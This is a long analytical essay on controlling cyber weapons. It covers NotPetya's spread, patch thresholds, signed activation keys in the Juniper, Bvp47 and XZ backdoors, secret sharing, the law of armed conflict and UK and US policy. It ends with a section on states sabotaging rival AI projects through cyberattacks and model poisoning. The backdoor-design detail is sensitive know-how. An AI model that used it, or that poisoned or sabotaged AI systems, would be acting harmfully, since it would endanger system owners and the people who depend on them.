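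NotPetya spread from the first computer through the victim's internal network, using EternalBlue and EternalRomance against unpatched machines. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others with ordinary Windows administration tools. One unpatched machine could therefore expose hundreds of patched ones if an administrator had logged in to it.

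NotPetya spread through internal networks rather than searching the internet at random, as WannaCry did. This limited which organisations it could reach but not which countries, because a multinational company's internal network may cover the whole world. It entered the Danish shipping company Maersk's network through one computer in Odesa that had M.E.Doc installed. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers. The Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack.

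Andy Greenberg's 2018 history of the attack in Wired magazine gives these losses for six companies:

| Company | Business | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines | 870 |
| FedEx, through TNT Express | Deliveries | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain | Building materials | 384 |
| Maersk | Shipping | 300 |
| Mondelez | Food | 188 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | 129 |

These losses add up to about $2.3 billion. The White House estimated the total damage from NotPetya at $10 billion, a rough figure but the one most people use. In Ukraine, the attack hit banks, hospitals, airports and government offices, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand.

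NotPetya's state developers had the information they needed for a precise target check but didn't build one in. ESET found that the attackers' backdoor in M.E.Doc collected the official registration number of each organisation that used the program, which would have let them pick victims one by one. Even restricting the payload to computers with M.E.Doc installed would have spared nearly all of Maersk's machines. Perhaps the attackers wanted the damage to spread to every company that did business in Ukraine, or perhaps they didn't care.

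### Would a constraint have helped?

Neither a target check nor an expiry date in the payloads the NSA used with EternalBlue would have prevented WannaCry. Even if those payloads had run on only one computer in one foreign ministry and deleted themselves everywhere else, the Shadow Brokers would still have published the exploit. WannaCry's developers would still have attached their own ransomware to it, because they had no use for the NSA's spying payload.

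Environmental keying could have protected the NSA's payload, as it seems to have done in Gauss, but not the exploit, which has to run before the key is available. At best, the operators could check what was visible of a computer from outside before sending the exploit, so that fewer people received it. But the NSA would still have had a readable copy that thieves could steal.

The idea behind a tool is even harder to protect. Once a capable group knows that part of Windows has a serious flaw, or that malware can replay false readings to a control room, it can look for its own way to do the same. Buckeye itself found a flaw to complete the method it had taken from the Equation Group.

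Built-in constraints therefore reduce proliferation mainly when the payload is specialised, and few outsiders could use such a payload anyway. Constraints on propagation also help, because they leave fewer copies where somebody might find them, but they don't protect against a theft like Williams's.

### What a patch does

A patch, by contrast, works against stolen copies, even if someone has removed the expiry date, because it changes the computers that the exploit would attack. It also disables the exploit for its original owner, which is presumably why the NSA waited so long to tell Microsoft. During the last year of that wait, Buckeye was exploiting one of the flaws that Microsoft fixed in the same set of patches.

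The contracts in the Williams case show that patches cost buyers and sellers money. The Russian broker generally paid part of the price after confirming that an exploit worked and the rest only if it kept working. Zero Day reports that in one case Williams promised at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. Exploit sellers sometimes find a way around a patch, but that takes more work and may fail.

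Patches protect slowly, because each owner has to install them. A simple calculation shows how many have to do so before a worm dies out. Suppose each infected computer would pass the worm to R others if nobody had installed the patch, and that a share p of computers now has it. Each infection then leads to R × (1 − p) new ones on average, and the outbreak shrinks only if this is below one:

p > 1 − 1/R

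If each infected computer would infect 10 others when none are patched (R = 10, an illustrative figure), more than 90% of computers need the patch to keep the outbreak from growing. If R is 50, the share rises to 98%. This calculation assumes that the worm has no other way into a computer. NotPetya had another way in, so a well-patched company could still lose most of its network.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A programmer can compare Windows before and after a patch to find the flaw it fixed, then attack computers that have not installed the patch. Owners of old devices are the most exposed. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) notes that every flaw in the Coruna kit already had a patch when Google saw the kit in use, yet three groups in a row had still used it. The US government then ordered its agencies to patch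 three of the flaws. Buckeye's exploit program also remained in development after both flaws it used had patches. The latest copy Symantec found dates from eleven days after Microsoft fixed the second flaw.

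## 2015–2024: tools that answer only to the holder of a secret key

Anyone with a copy of EternalBlue could use it, but some other tools do nothing until they receive a command made with a secret key. Such an activation key is the nearest thing in software to the coded lock on a warhead, because somebody outside the weapon has to approve its use. Three cases that became public between 2015 and 2024 show how this protection can succeed or fail: a random number generator in firewalls from the American company Juniper, a spying tool that its discoverers named Bvp47, and a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression programs for Linux.

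### A public key in the tool

A password inside a program protects nothing once an analyst has the file. Public-key cryptography avoids this by using two keys, which the developers generate together. The holder of the private key can sign a message by computing a number from the key and the message. Someone with only the public key can check a signature but can't make one, and there is no known practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

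An activation key can then work like this:

1. The operators keep the private key and put the public key in the tool.
2. The tool waits on the target computer and ignores ordinary traffic.
3. The operators write a command, sign it with the private key, and send the command and signature together.
4. The tool checks the signature with the public key. It carries out the command if the signature is valid and otherwise does nothing.

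An analyst who captures the tool gets only the public key, but can make as many copies of the tool as needed and guess without limit. At the 10^11 guesses a second assumed for Gauss, a computer would try every twelve-digit code in ten seconds, so activation keys have to be much longer. Finding a private key of the kind used in the XZ backdoor would take about 10^67 operations with the best known methods.

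However, as with a plain target check, someone with a copy can delete the signature check or replace the public key, then plant the altered version elsewhere. The signature check stops strangers from taking over the copies that the operators have planted, but not from building their own.

### Juniper and the constant Q

In December 2015 Juniper announced it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. The code let an attacker decrypt traffic on virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that organisations use between offices. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, 2016) traced this vulnerability to a change in a constant called Q.

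The constant belonged to Dual_EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the generator can work out the keys. Dual_EC uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that one can add together and therefore multiply by whole numbers. Two of the points, P and Q, are public. The generator also has a secret number s, and at each step it does two things:

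- It outputs most of the x-coordinate of the point sQ.
- It takes the x-coordinate of the point sP as its next secret number.

Suppose the person who chose Q knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from the output and multiply it by d:

d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

The x-coordinate of the result is the generator's next secret number, which determines all its later output. ScreenOS revealed 30 of the 32 bytes of the coordinate, leaving only 65,536 possibilities to try. Anyone who doesn't know d would have to compute it from P and Q, which would be feasible only if elliptic-curve cryptography in general were broken. Q therefore works as a public key, and d as the private key.

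*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, the 2018 journal version of the study, reconstructs what happened from dozens of ScreenOS releases. Juniper added Dual_EC in October 2008, with its own Q. It later said that a second generator processed the output before use, which would have prevented the attack, but a programming flaw kept the second generator from running. Juniper has not explained how it chose its Q, so it is not publicly known whether anyone had the matching d. If the NSA had d, this was an example of what the agency calls NOBUS ("nobody but us"), meaning access that only the agency can use.

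In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code, replaced the constant Q, and changed the expected result of a self-test so that the new constant would pass. Juniper then distributed the intruder's Q to its customers for more than three years. No test of the output could have revealed the change, because the numbers looked as random as before. To confirm the attack worked, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew the secret value d, and decrypted a connection in each of three VPN configurations.

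The intruder did not need the original private key, d, because they replaced the matching public key, Q. Guarding a private key does not protect against such a replacement. Juniper's first repair, in 2015, put its old Q back, which would have restored access to anyone who knew the old d. Juniper agreed to remove Dual_EC only after the press covered the researchers' results.

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers*, published in September 2021, reports that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to the use of Dual_EC. Citing an internal document and two people involved in Juniper's investigation, it also reports that APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, made the change in 2012. If both claims are right, an American requirement gave a rival state a ready-made way to read the traffic of Juniper's customers, who included the US government.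 Without Dual_EC, an intruder would have had to make much larger changes to the code, which someone would have been more likely to notice.

The generator was part of a commercial product and may not have been a deliberate backdoor. But an intruder could make the same change to a cyber weapon by replacing the public key in the developers' source code. Every copy the developers released afterwards would then accept the intruder's commands.

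### Bvp47 and the leaked key

In 2013 researchers at Pangu Lab, a Chinese security company, found a backdoor on a Linux computer at a Chinese government organisation. Pangu Lab's *Bvp47 Top-tier Backdoor of US NSA Equation Group* (2022) reports that the tool would run normally only with a check code tied to the infected computer, a restriction similar in purpose to environmental keying. The researchers cracked that code and got the tool running, but they could not activate its remote control without the operators' private key.

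The key was in an archive that the Shadow Brokers opened to the public in April 2017. It was in the same directory as the program for controlling the backdoor. Pangu Lab used the two together to activate Bvp47 on its own test machines.

iTnews' *Chinese researchers attribute 'top-tier' backdoor to NSA Equation Group* noted that not everyone was convinced by the findings. A match between a private key and a public key is very strong evidence, though, since it could not plausibly happen by chance. It shows that Bvp47 and the leaked files have the same origin. The link to the NSA depends on where the leaked files came from. Pangu Lab points out that a 16-character code prescribed in an NSA manual also appears in 47 of them. The 2013 date rests on the company's word.

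If the date is right, the lock kept skilled analysts from operating a captured tool for about four years. It failed because someone had stored the key with the equipment it unlocked. The leaked files also listed potential victims of this family of backdoors, 287 targets in 45 countries according to Pangu Lab. Anyone who downloaded the archive could have tried the key on them. If the operators had used one pair of keys for many computers, the leaked key would have worked on all of them.

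The first Shadow Brokers release gave the backdoors' operators about eight months' warning before the key was published. That was long enough to remove the backdoors they could still reach or to install a new public key in them. Whether they did either is unknown.

### The XZ backdoor and its single key holder

On 29 March 2024, the programmer Andres Freund disclosed a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils. Someone using the name Jia Tan had planted it in two files that looked like test data. Nobody has publicly established who this was or whether a state was involved.

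The backdoor interfered with OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to Linux servers remotely. It let its owner run any command on an affected server, but only if the command had a valid signature. Securelist's *XZ backdoor* explains that the signature also covered a fingerprint of the particular server, so if a defender recorded a command sent to one server and resent it to another, the second server would ignore it. Patrakov (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, passed on an early analysis by the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who called the access "gated/unreplayable".

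The developers hid the public key by scattering its individual bits across 456 ordinary machine instructions. Kaspersky's analysts recovered it but could not use it to issue commands. Unlike with Bvp47, no private key has become public.

The secret key requirement did not limit where the backdoor spread. XZ Utils is part of many Linux systems, and the backdoor was on its way to every one that met its technical conditions. BTW Media attributes the limited damage to timing and to the way Linux distributors release software. Freund's warning came while the affected versions were mostly in test releases and other early editions, and the distributors withdrew them.

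Had the backdoor reached ordinary servers, criminals could not have used it as they used EternalBlue. The keyholder could have attacked a single server or as many as possible, and the servers' owners could not have known which to expect. An activation key restricts who can use a tool, but the keyholder still decides how widely to use it.

### Compared with a permissive action link

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents the people who have a nuclear weapon from using it without a code that other people hold. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that American engineers also had to keep a technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery from learning the code that unlocks all the others. American systems now use public-key cryptography for this, according to the chapter. The XZ backdoor had a similar property, since someone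 who captured a command sent to one server could not use it to control another.

The two kinds of lock are similar in that respect, but their keys can be handled very differently. The private key for Bvp47 was in the operators' toolkit, which is like keeping the code in the same bunker as the warhead. To get the benefit of a PAL, an agency would have to give the private key to a separate office, which would sign each command after approving it. Nothing in the three cases shows that any agency has done this.

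An activation key could control an agency's own operators better than a simple code can, because headquarters can keep the key and send only a signature that authorises one action on one computer. Once headquarters releases a code, the troops have it. According to an article on the military affairs site War on the Rocks, American nuclear safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises any use, and the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. An activation key would not restrain the developers, however. An insider like Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, could build a version with his own public key in it.

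Software's clearest disadvantage compared with a modern warhead is its weaker protection against theft. A warhead should become useless if a thief cuts into it, but a program still works after a thief removes its signature check. Developers can improve this protection by keeping the payload encrypted and sending the decryption key only with the order to act. In a 2015 incident that Pangu Lab investigated, the intruders' second-stage file was unreadable for a similar reason. But once the payload has run, a victim who was recording the computer's memory may have a readable copy.

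Tamper protection, like the self-removal in Duqu and Flame, does not delete copies that someone has already saved. Bvp47 included a self-destruct feature, but Pangu Lab still extracted the tool.

Recalling a cyber weapon is easier than recalling a nuclear one in one way, because operators can send a signed order to delete it without collecting it. They can also replace the keys. Nuclear weapons need a similar change of codes if a president authorises their use in a crisis and the troops then stand down, because the old codes are no longer secret. But operators can replace the keys only on copies they can still contact. A copy that has lost contact will still accept the old key, even from someone who has stolen it.

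### Splitting the key

The two-person rule for nuclear weapons also works well for software. The simplest version puts two public keys in the tool and requires a signature from each of two people. Secret sharing, which Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979, is more flexible. It divides one key among several people so that any large enough group of them can rebuild it.

For example, let the secret be 1,234. The organiser picks a random slope, say 57, and draws the line y = 1,234 + 57x. Three officials each receive one point on it:

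| Official | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,291 |
| B | 2 | 1,348 |
| C | 3 | 1,405 |

A and C can subtract their values and divide by two to get the slope, 57, and then subtract 57 from 1,291 to get the secret. Any other pair can do the same. One official alone has only a single point, and a line through it could lead to any secret. (Real systems use a form of arithmetic in which a single share gives no information about the secret.) Anderson's chapter extends the idea to a rule for Britain that would let two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals arm a weapon if the prime minister had been assassinated.

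Rebuilding the key briefly puts the whole key on one computer, where somebody could copy it, a risk that separate signatures avoid.

Neither method makes people pay attention. If five people check independently and each misses an error one time in ten, all five should miss it only once in 100,000 times. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana after a series of people had skipped their checks or done them poorly. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. People tend to check less when they know that others will check too, and a second official who signs whatever the first one signed adds very little.

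### When no order can arrive

Behind an air gap, operators can't send a signed command when they want to, which makes an activation key much harder to use.

Nuclear planners faced the same conflict with submarines. The British government worried that under the American system, a submarine commander might be unable to fire after an attack had killed everyone with the authority to release the codes. It therefore let the officers control the arming material, which was kept in safes on board with a letter from the prime minister about when to use the weapons. This weakened the lock but allowed the weapons to work without communications.

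A signed command can in principle cross an air gap, because checking a signature needs no connection. Copies of Stuxnet passed updates to each other on USB sticks, and a signed order could travel the same way. But the order might take weeks to arrive or never get there, and the operators might not learn what happened. If it were an order to stop, the attack would continue in the meantime.

The developers therefore have to choose what the tool does if it receives no order. If it stays idle until an order arrives, it is safer but may never do its job. If it acts unless ordered to stop, it is more likely to succeed, but the keyholder no longer has useful control over it. Stuxnet acted without waiting for an order, and waiting was probably unattractive to a state that had spent years trying to reach Natanz.

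### Control through the operators' servers

Most targets are not behind an air gap, so operators can have much more control over the weapons they use against them. Baiardi and Sammartino argue in *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems* that analysts have paid too much attention to Stuxnet, which was unusual because its target was offline. They treat a cyber weapon as one part of a system that includes an attack infrastructure, a network of hijacked computers through which the operators stay in contact with every copy of the weapon.

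Operators have the most control when the tool first spreads without a payload. Each copy reports what kind of computer it has reached, and the operators decide whether that computer is a target. They send a payload only to the targets, choose when it acts, and order the other copies to delete themselves. They can also correct mistakes in the code after release.

Having operators decide whether to send the payload to each target is probably the best available answer to several of the problems with built-in checks. The operators can account for changes at the target that a built-in check would miss. A bystander who finds the tool will not find the payload, because the operators never sent it to the bystander's machine. If the operators misjudge one target, they need not repeat the mistake at others.

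The argument has some limits. Baiardi and Sammartino focus mainly on keeping weapons effective, and the channel that lets operators recall a tool also lets them give it new targets. Every message sent over that channel gives defenders another chance to detect the tool. Much of their evidence also comes from criminal malware, and they assume that states can use the same methods.

The weak point is the infrastructure, because while it is down the operators can neither direct their copies of the malware nor call them off. Baiardi and Sammartino's main example is Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details and grew into a service that delivered other criminals' malware. Police forces took down its infrastructure in January 2021 in Operation Ladybird, but Emotet came back in 2022 before finally disappearing.

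If the copies of a tool obey any message from the right server, whoever seizes that server controls them. If they require a signature and the operators keep the private key elsewhere, the server's new owner can cut the connection but can't give orders. An activation key and an attack infrastructure therefore work much better together than alone.

Even then, the operator cannot reach the copies. Baiardi and Sammartino recommend that defenders first dismantle an opponent's infrastructure, which makes sense for defence but also removes the means of recalling them. A developer could make each copy delete itself unless it receives fresh signed permission every week, so that a seizure would end the operation instead of leaving stray copies behind. But defenders could then disarm the tool by blocking its traffic, as Iran probably did with traffic to Stuxnet's servers in August 2010. Operators who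 want a weapon to survive such blocking will be tempted to let it run without permission.

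## 2017–2026: proposals and rules for limiting cyber weapons

Operators who want to be able to recall a cyber weapon have to accept that defenders may block it. How much control a state should give up to avoid that is a policy question. Researchers who have addressed it mostly want limits in the code, while Britain and the United States, in their published documents, rely mainly on supervising the people who run the operations.

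### Weapons that can be aimed

Early internet worms infected everything they could reach, which gave cyber weapons a reputation for being indiscriminate. Steven Bellovin, the computer scientist who had pieced together the history of nuclear locks, disputed this with Susan Landau and Herbert Lin in *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons* (2017). They call a weapon targetable if it meets two conditions:

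1. The attacker can direct it at explicitly designated targets.
2. When the attacker does so, it keeps significant harm to everyone else to a minimum.

Their main example is Stuxnet, and the others are the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008 and Sony Pictures in 2014. They argue that none of the four did significant damage beyond its target, but for different reasons. The attackers of Estonia and Georgia flooded particular sites with traffic, so nothing spread. At Sony, the intruders explored the network for months and chose which systems to break into. Only Stuxnet had to identify its target without human help.

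To meet the first condition, the attacker has to know where the target is and what distinguishes it from similar systems. A network address helps but is not enough, because organisations share addresses and addresses are reassigned. The weapon therefore also has to check its surroundings on arrival against as many details of the target as possible, ideally including the serial numbers of particular components.

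The second condition requires the attacker to know everything that depends on the target, which is much harder to find out. An attacker who wrecks a foreign ministry's mail server may not know that the health ministry uses it too. If the target runs on a rented machine in a commercial data centre, the attacker may have to break in once just to find out who else is on it. Partial damage can also be worse than destruction, since other computers can often cope with a lost connection but may keep using corrupted data.

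A flood of traffic aimed at one website can also affect others. In the article's example, 10,000 home computers each send 10 megabits a second, up to 100 gigabits a second in total. The website's own connection might carry 500 megabits a second, so the flood is 200 times its capacity. The excess can overload the internet provider's links and affect its other customers.

A target check helps mostly with the first condition. It would not spare a hospital that depends on the fuel depot.

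Bellovin, Landau and Lin suggest three measures against reuse. A small program can break in, fetch the payload and delete itself, so that anyone who searches the computer later finds no exploit. Developers can encrypt the payload with a key taken from the target, as in Gauss. Once the weapon has served its purpose, the attacker can disclose the flaws it used so that others can patch them.

The first measure fails against a victim who records incoming traffic, as Buckeye may have done. The paper concedes that disclosure can also speed up attacks on those who don't patch.

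### Aitel's objections

Dave Aitel criticized a draft of the article in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016). He had worked for the NSA and founded a company that sold hacking tools for security testing. His main complaint was that the draft put spying tools and destructive tools in one class, and he asked whether Gauss was a cyber weapon.

This objection is largely right in legal terms, because the law of armed conflict restricts attacks, and copying a file is not normally an attack. The published article separates "cyber exploitation" from "cyberattack" but classes the tools for both as weapons. The distinction matters much less to whether others can reuse a tool, as EternalBlue showed.

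Aitel also thought the historical record showed that reuse was "not a real risk". He wrote that nobody had repurposed Stuxnet's code, and he doubted that the leak of source code from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, had led to anything. But criminals had started using a Flash exploit from that leak within days in July 2015. Buckeye had been using a version of an NSA backdoor for more than three months when Aitel wrote, although the public learned of it only in 2019. WannaCry and NotPetya followed within a year of his writing.

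A narrower version of Aitel's claim holds. He pointed out that cyber tools are whole systems that include infrastructure and people, and there is still no public case of anyone redeploying a complete system like Stuxnet. He also asked why anyone should worry about proliferation if targeted weapons take so much skill and intelligence. That skill goes largely into the payload and the target check, while thieves mostly want the exploit.

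He was half right about disclosure. He argued that publishing a flaw often fails to reduce the number of vulnerable computers, and gave Stuxnet as his example. Attackers were still using the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet exploited years later, but a working patch protected the computers that had it.

Aitel's strongest point was about a passage in the draft, which suggested that publishing an attack method might count as proliferation. He feared this would encourage export controls that stopped researchers from sharing their work. The published article does not include the passage. If governments had adopted the idea, they might have restricted reports that defenders needed, such as Symantec's on Stuxnet.

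The article also discusses marking hospitals and other protected sites with a special file that weapons would look for. Aitel objected that searching for the file would give an intruder away, and the authors acknowledge the problem. An army could also put the file on its own computers. Aitel's blog version, *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), adds a norm he would have preferred: where possible, states should plant only backdoors that nobody else can use.

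### What the law of armed conflict requires

Suppose two countries are at war and one wants to release a worm against the other's military fuel depot. Four duties matter most:

- **Distinction.** The attacker may attack only military objectives, and may not use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires.
- **Proportionality.** The expected harm to civilians and their property must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
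- **Precautions.** The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm excessive.
- **Review.** Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

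The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study that international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, applies these duties to software in the most detail. Its second edition came out in 2017. The manual considers a worm indiscriminate if the harm it causes is uncontrollable. It does not consider a worm unlawful merely because it spreads uncontrollably, since the spread of harmless code does not count.

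By that standard, a strict target check can determine whether a worm is lawful, while an expiry date has much less effect on its legality.

| Duty | What a target check adds | What an expiry date adds |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Confines the payload to chosen equipment | Very little |
| Proportionality | Lowers the expected harm, except to people who depend on the target | Limits how long harm can continue, if it stops the payload |
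| Verifying the target | Repeats the check on arrival | Nothing |
| Cancelling or suspending | Works only if the change shows up in the equipment | Works only on a date fixed in advance |
| Review | Gives reviewers a limit they can test | Gives reviewers a limit they can test |

A target check identifies equipment, but the legal test concerns how that equipment is used. If an army depot and a civilian depot use the same model of pump, somebody has to decide beforehand which one is the military objective and find a difference the code can detect.

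The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest to meet with built-in features. The duty requires only what is feasible, so a state could argue that it had no way to reach a copy of the weapon behind an air gap. But the state chose to release a weapon it could not recall, and a reviewer ought to ask whether it had an alternative.

Requiring an expiry mechanism has a precedent in a 1907 Hague convention, which bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. No treaty requires a similar mechanism in malware, and Stuxnet's expiry date let it operate for about three years.

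### Infection without damage

The Tallinn experts disagreed about when a computer's loss of function legally counts as damage. Most thought it does if physical parts have to be replaced. Some of this majority would also count a computer that needs its operating system reinstalled, and a few experts thought loss of function counts however the attacker caused it.

The PCs that Maersk had to reinstall after NotPetya were damaged under the wider of these views but not under the narrowest, which would still count any physical harm that followed. A dormant copy of Stuxnet on an office computer would probably not count as damage under any of them.

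States use most of these tools outside armed conflict, where the main question is whether an infection violates the other country's sovereignty. In a chapter of *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects* (MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues, 2026), a serving official of the National Cyber Force, Britain's offensive cyber organisation, writes under the name DW that Britain holds that concepts associated with sovereignty do not necessarily apply to cyberspace, whereas France holds that they do. China says that infringing on its cyber infrastructure is a wrongful act under international law. If a harmless copy strays onto a French or Chinese computer, that country could therefore consider it a violation when Britain does not. Only limits on propagation would help to prevent such infections.

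### Responsible Cyber Offense

Aitel later helped write a set of norms himself. *Responsible Cyber Offense* (Adams, Aitel and colleagues, 2021) starts from two spying operations that came to light within months of each other. Russian operators put a backdoor in software from the company SolarWinds, which gave them a way into thousands of organisations, but they disabled almost all the backdoors without using them. Chinese operators put backdoors on hundreds of thousands of Microsoft Exchange servers and protected them with easily guessed passwords, so criminals could get in too. *Responsible Cyber Offense* treats the Russian operation as somewhat responsible and the Chinese one as reckless.

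They propose that states test their tools before use, select targets carefully, avoid routing operations through dangerous devices such as medical equipment, and keep third parties out of their backdoors. They also want political authorisation and logs of what operators do. For worms, they ask for clear boundaries, a target check, and a kill switch that the operator can use "at all times".

The kill switch is the most demanding of these. Taken literally, this requirement would forbid a worm from crossing an air gap, as Stuxnet did, and the paper does not say whether this is intended. The paper also does not call for an expiry date, which would at least limit the spread of a worm that has lost contact.

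The norm on backdoors in effect requires an activation key or something equally strong. Following it would have kept criminals out of the Exchange servers. But the XZ backdoor satisfied this norm while on its way to Linux systems around the world, so a state would also have to follow the targeting norm.

None of the norms deals with theft from the developers, so an agency could follow all of them and still lose its exploits to someone like Peter Williams.

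DGAP, a German foreign policy institute, notes that there is still no commonly accepted framework for telling responsible cyberattacks from irresponsible ones. The authors doubt that their norms would soon restrain blatantly dangerous behaviour, but they hope Russia and China might accept reciprocal limits on careless methods more readily than demands to stop hacking.

### Britain's three principles

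The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) commits Britain to operations that are accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountable operations comply with domestic and international law and with national values. Precise operations are carefully timed and targeted, and calibrated ones take account of wider effects such as escalation. According to The Record, a news site, Britain contrasted this approach with "reckless" operations such as NotPetya and the Exchange hack.

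The document says capabilities should be predictable and controllable, but does not explain how to make them so or mention target checks, expiry dates or activation keys. It describes supervision in more detail: ministers approve operations, a commissioner reviews the use of legal powers, and a parliamentary committee provides oversight.

The National Cyber Force prefers to build "blocks of capability" that it can use against many targets with little tailoring, because it can't predict every threat. This suits an organisation that has to react quickly. But a general-purpose block is also more useful to anyone who steals it than a payload written for one plant, and its precision has to come mostly from the operators' decisions.

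In the 2026 collection, DW proposes replacing "precise" with "proportionate". Developing a tool for one target is costly, and a patch can block the attack within hours. DW would let operators use AI tools that, within set boundaries, switch quickly from a planned target to other proportionate ones. DW denies that this would make operations indiscriminate. The chapter is not government policy. A target check depends on choosing the target in advance, however, and the proposal would give that up.

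It is hard to tell whether British operations follow the principles. Britain generally does not acknowledge its operations, and MacColl and colleagues report an almost complete lack of primary evidence about them.

### The American memorandum of August 2026

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets private companies hack foreign criminals on the government's behalf. *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026) covers both spying and operations that disrupt or destroy systems. Its definition of disruptive or destructive operations includes industrial control systems, so an operation could in principle involve programmable logic controllers (PLCs).

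The main limits are these:

- Two directors, one from the Department of Justice and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.
- They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law.
- A company that discovers it has gone beyond the approved limits must stop and report it immediately.
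- Targets must be foreign criminal groups that are not part of a government or wholly under its direction. The government will assume that a group qualifies unless clear intelligence links it to a state.

The public text requires no technical limits in the tools, such as target checks, expiry dates, kill switches or activation keys. It also has no rules on testing the tools or disclosing flaws afterwards. A classified annex may contain such requirements, and so may the operating procedures, which the directors have until 11 October 2026 to establish. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), a law firm's alert, advises companies to wait for the procedures.

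| Limit | Adams and colleagues, 2021 | National Cyber Force, 2023 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target check | Yes, for worms | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Expiry date | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Way to stop | Kill switch in worms | "Controllable" tools | Company must stop if it exceeds its approval |
| Keeping others out of backdoors | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
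| Approval | Political authorisation | Ministers | Two directors, in writing |

The duty to stop may restrict the tools indirectly, because a company can't stop a worm it can't contact, and a cautious director would probably refuse to approve one. But the duty begins only when the company discovers the problem, and all three examples in the text involve Americans or computers in the United States. A hospital in Brazil that shares a server with a criminal group would have to rely on the limits the directors set for that operation.

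The approval rule resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, except that nothing in the software enforces it. A company's employee could still run the tool without approval, or sell it. The government may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company would forfeit if it broke its contract. The bond is a small fraction of the loss prosecutors claimed in the Williams case, and vetting might not have stopped Williams either.

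### What outsiders can verify

Analysts who capture a tool can read a plain target check or an expiry date, and can confirm that a backdoor requires a signature. They can also see some of the operators' behaviour, such as their use of guessable passwords on the Exchange servers. They can't tell whether the developers tested the tool, whether a lawyer reviewed it, or who approved its use. Their sample is also biased, because careful operations are less likely to leave a copy behind.

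To prove its restraint, a state would have to show someone the code. That would expose the exploit and, if the target check is readable, the target. Environmental keying makes proof harder because outsiders can't read the payload. Two of the aims that Bellovin, Landau and Lin set out, limiting harm and preventing reuse, therefore conflict when a state has to prove its restraint to others.

That leaves inspectors inside the government. Britain's commissioner and parliamentary committee are separate from the force they oversee, though they can publish little about individual operations. The American programme's directors will report on it themselves to two White House officials, first by 8 February 2027 and then every year. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish the reports.

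## 2025–2026: cyber tools that could hit AI facilities

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper about states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. As Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarise the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so capable states would probably threaten to sabotage the rival's project first. A cyberattack is one of the milder ways to do that, and the data centre where the rival trains its models is an obvious target.

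### Sabotage as a threat

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that raced for superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project, so it would not race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic paper on the idea, lists the means as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement and adds model poisoning, or tampering with a model's training to make the model faulty. In the most extreme cases, states would destroy data centres or the supply chain for AI chips.

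*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents: the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyber sabotage of North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work. These are better precedents for sabotage than for deterrence. An attack can't deter people who don't know about it, and Stuxnet's attackers wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts.

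A threat works only if the rival believes it, so a state making a cyber threat has to reveal something about its tool. But a rival who learns which flaw the tool exploits can patch that flaw. Missiles don't have this problem, because a state can display them publicly without making them less useful.

### Objections and newer work

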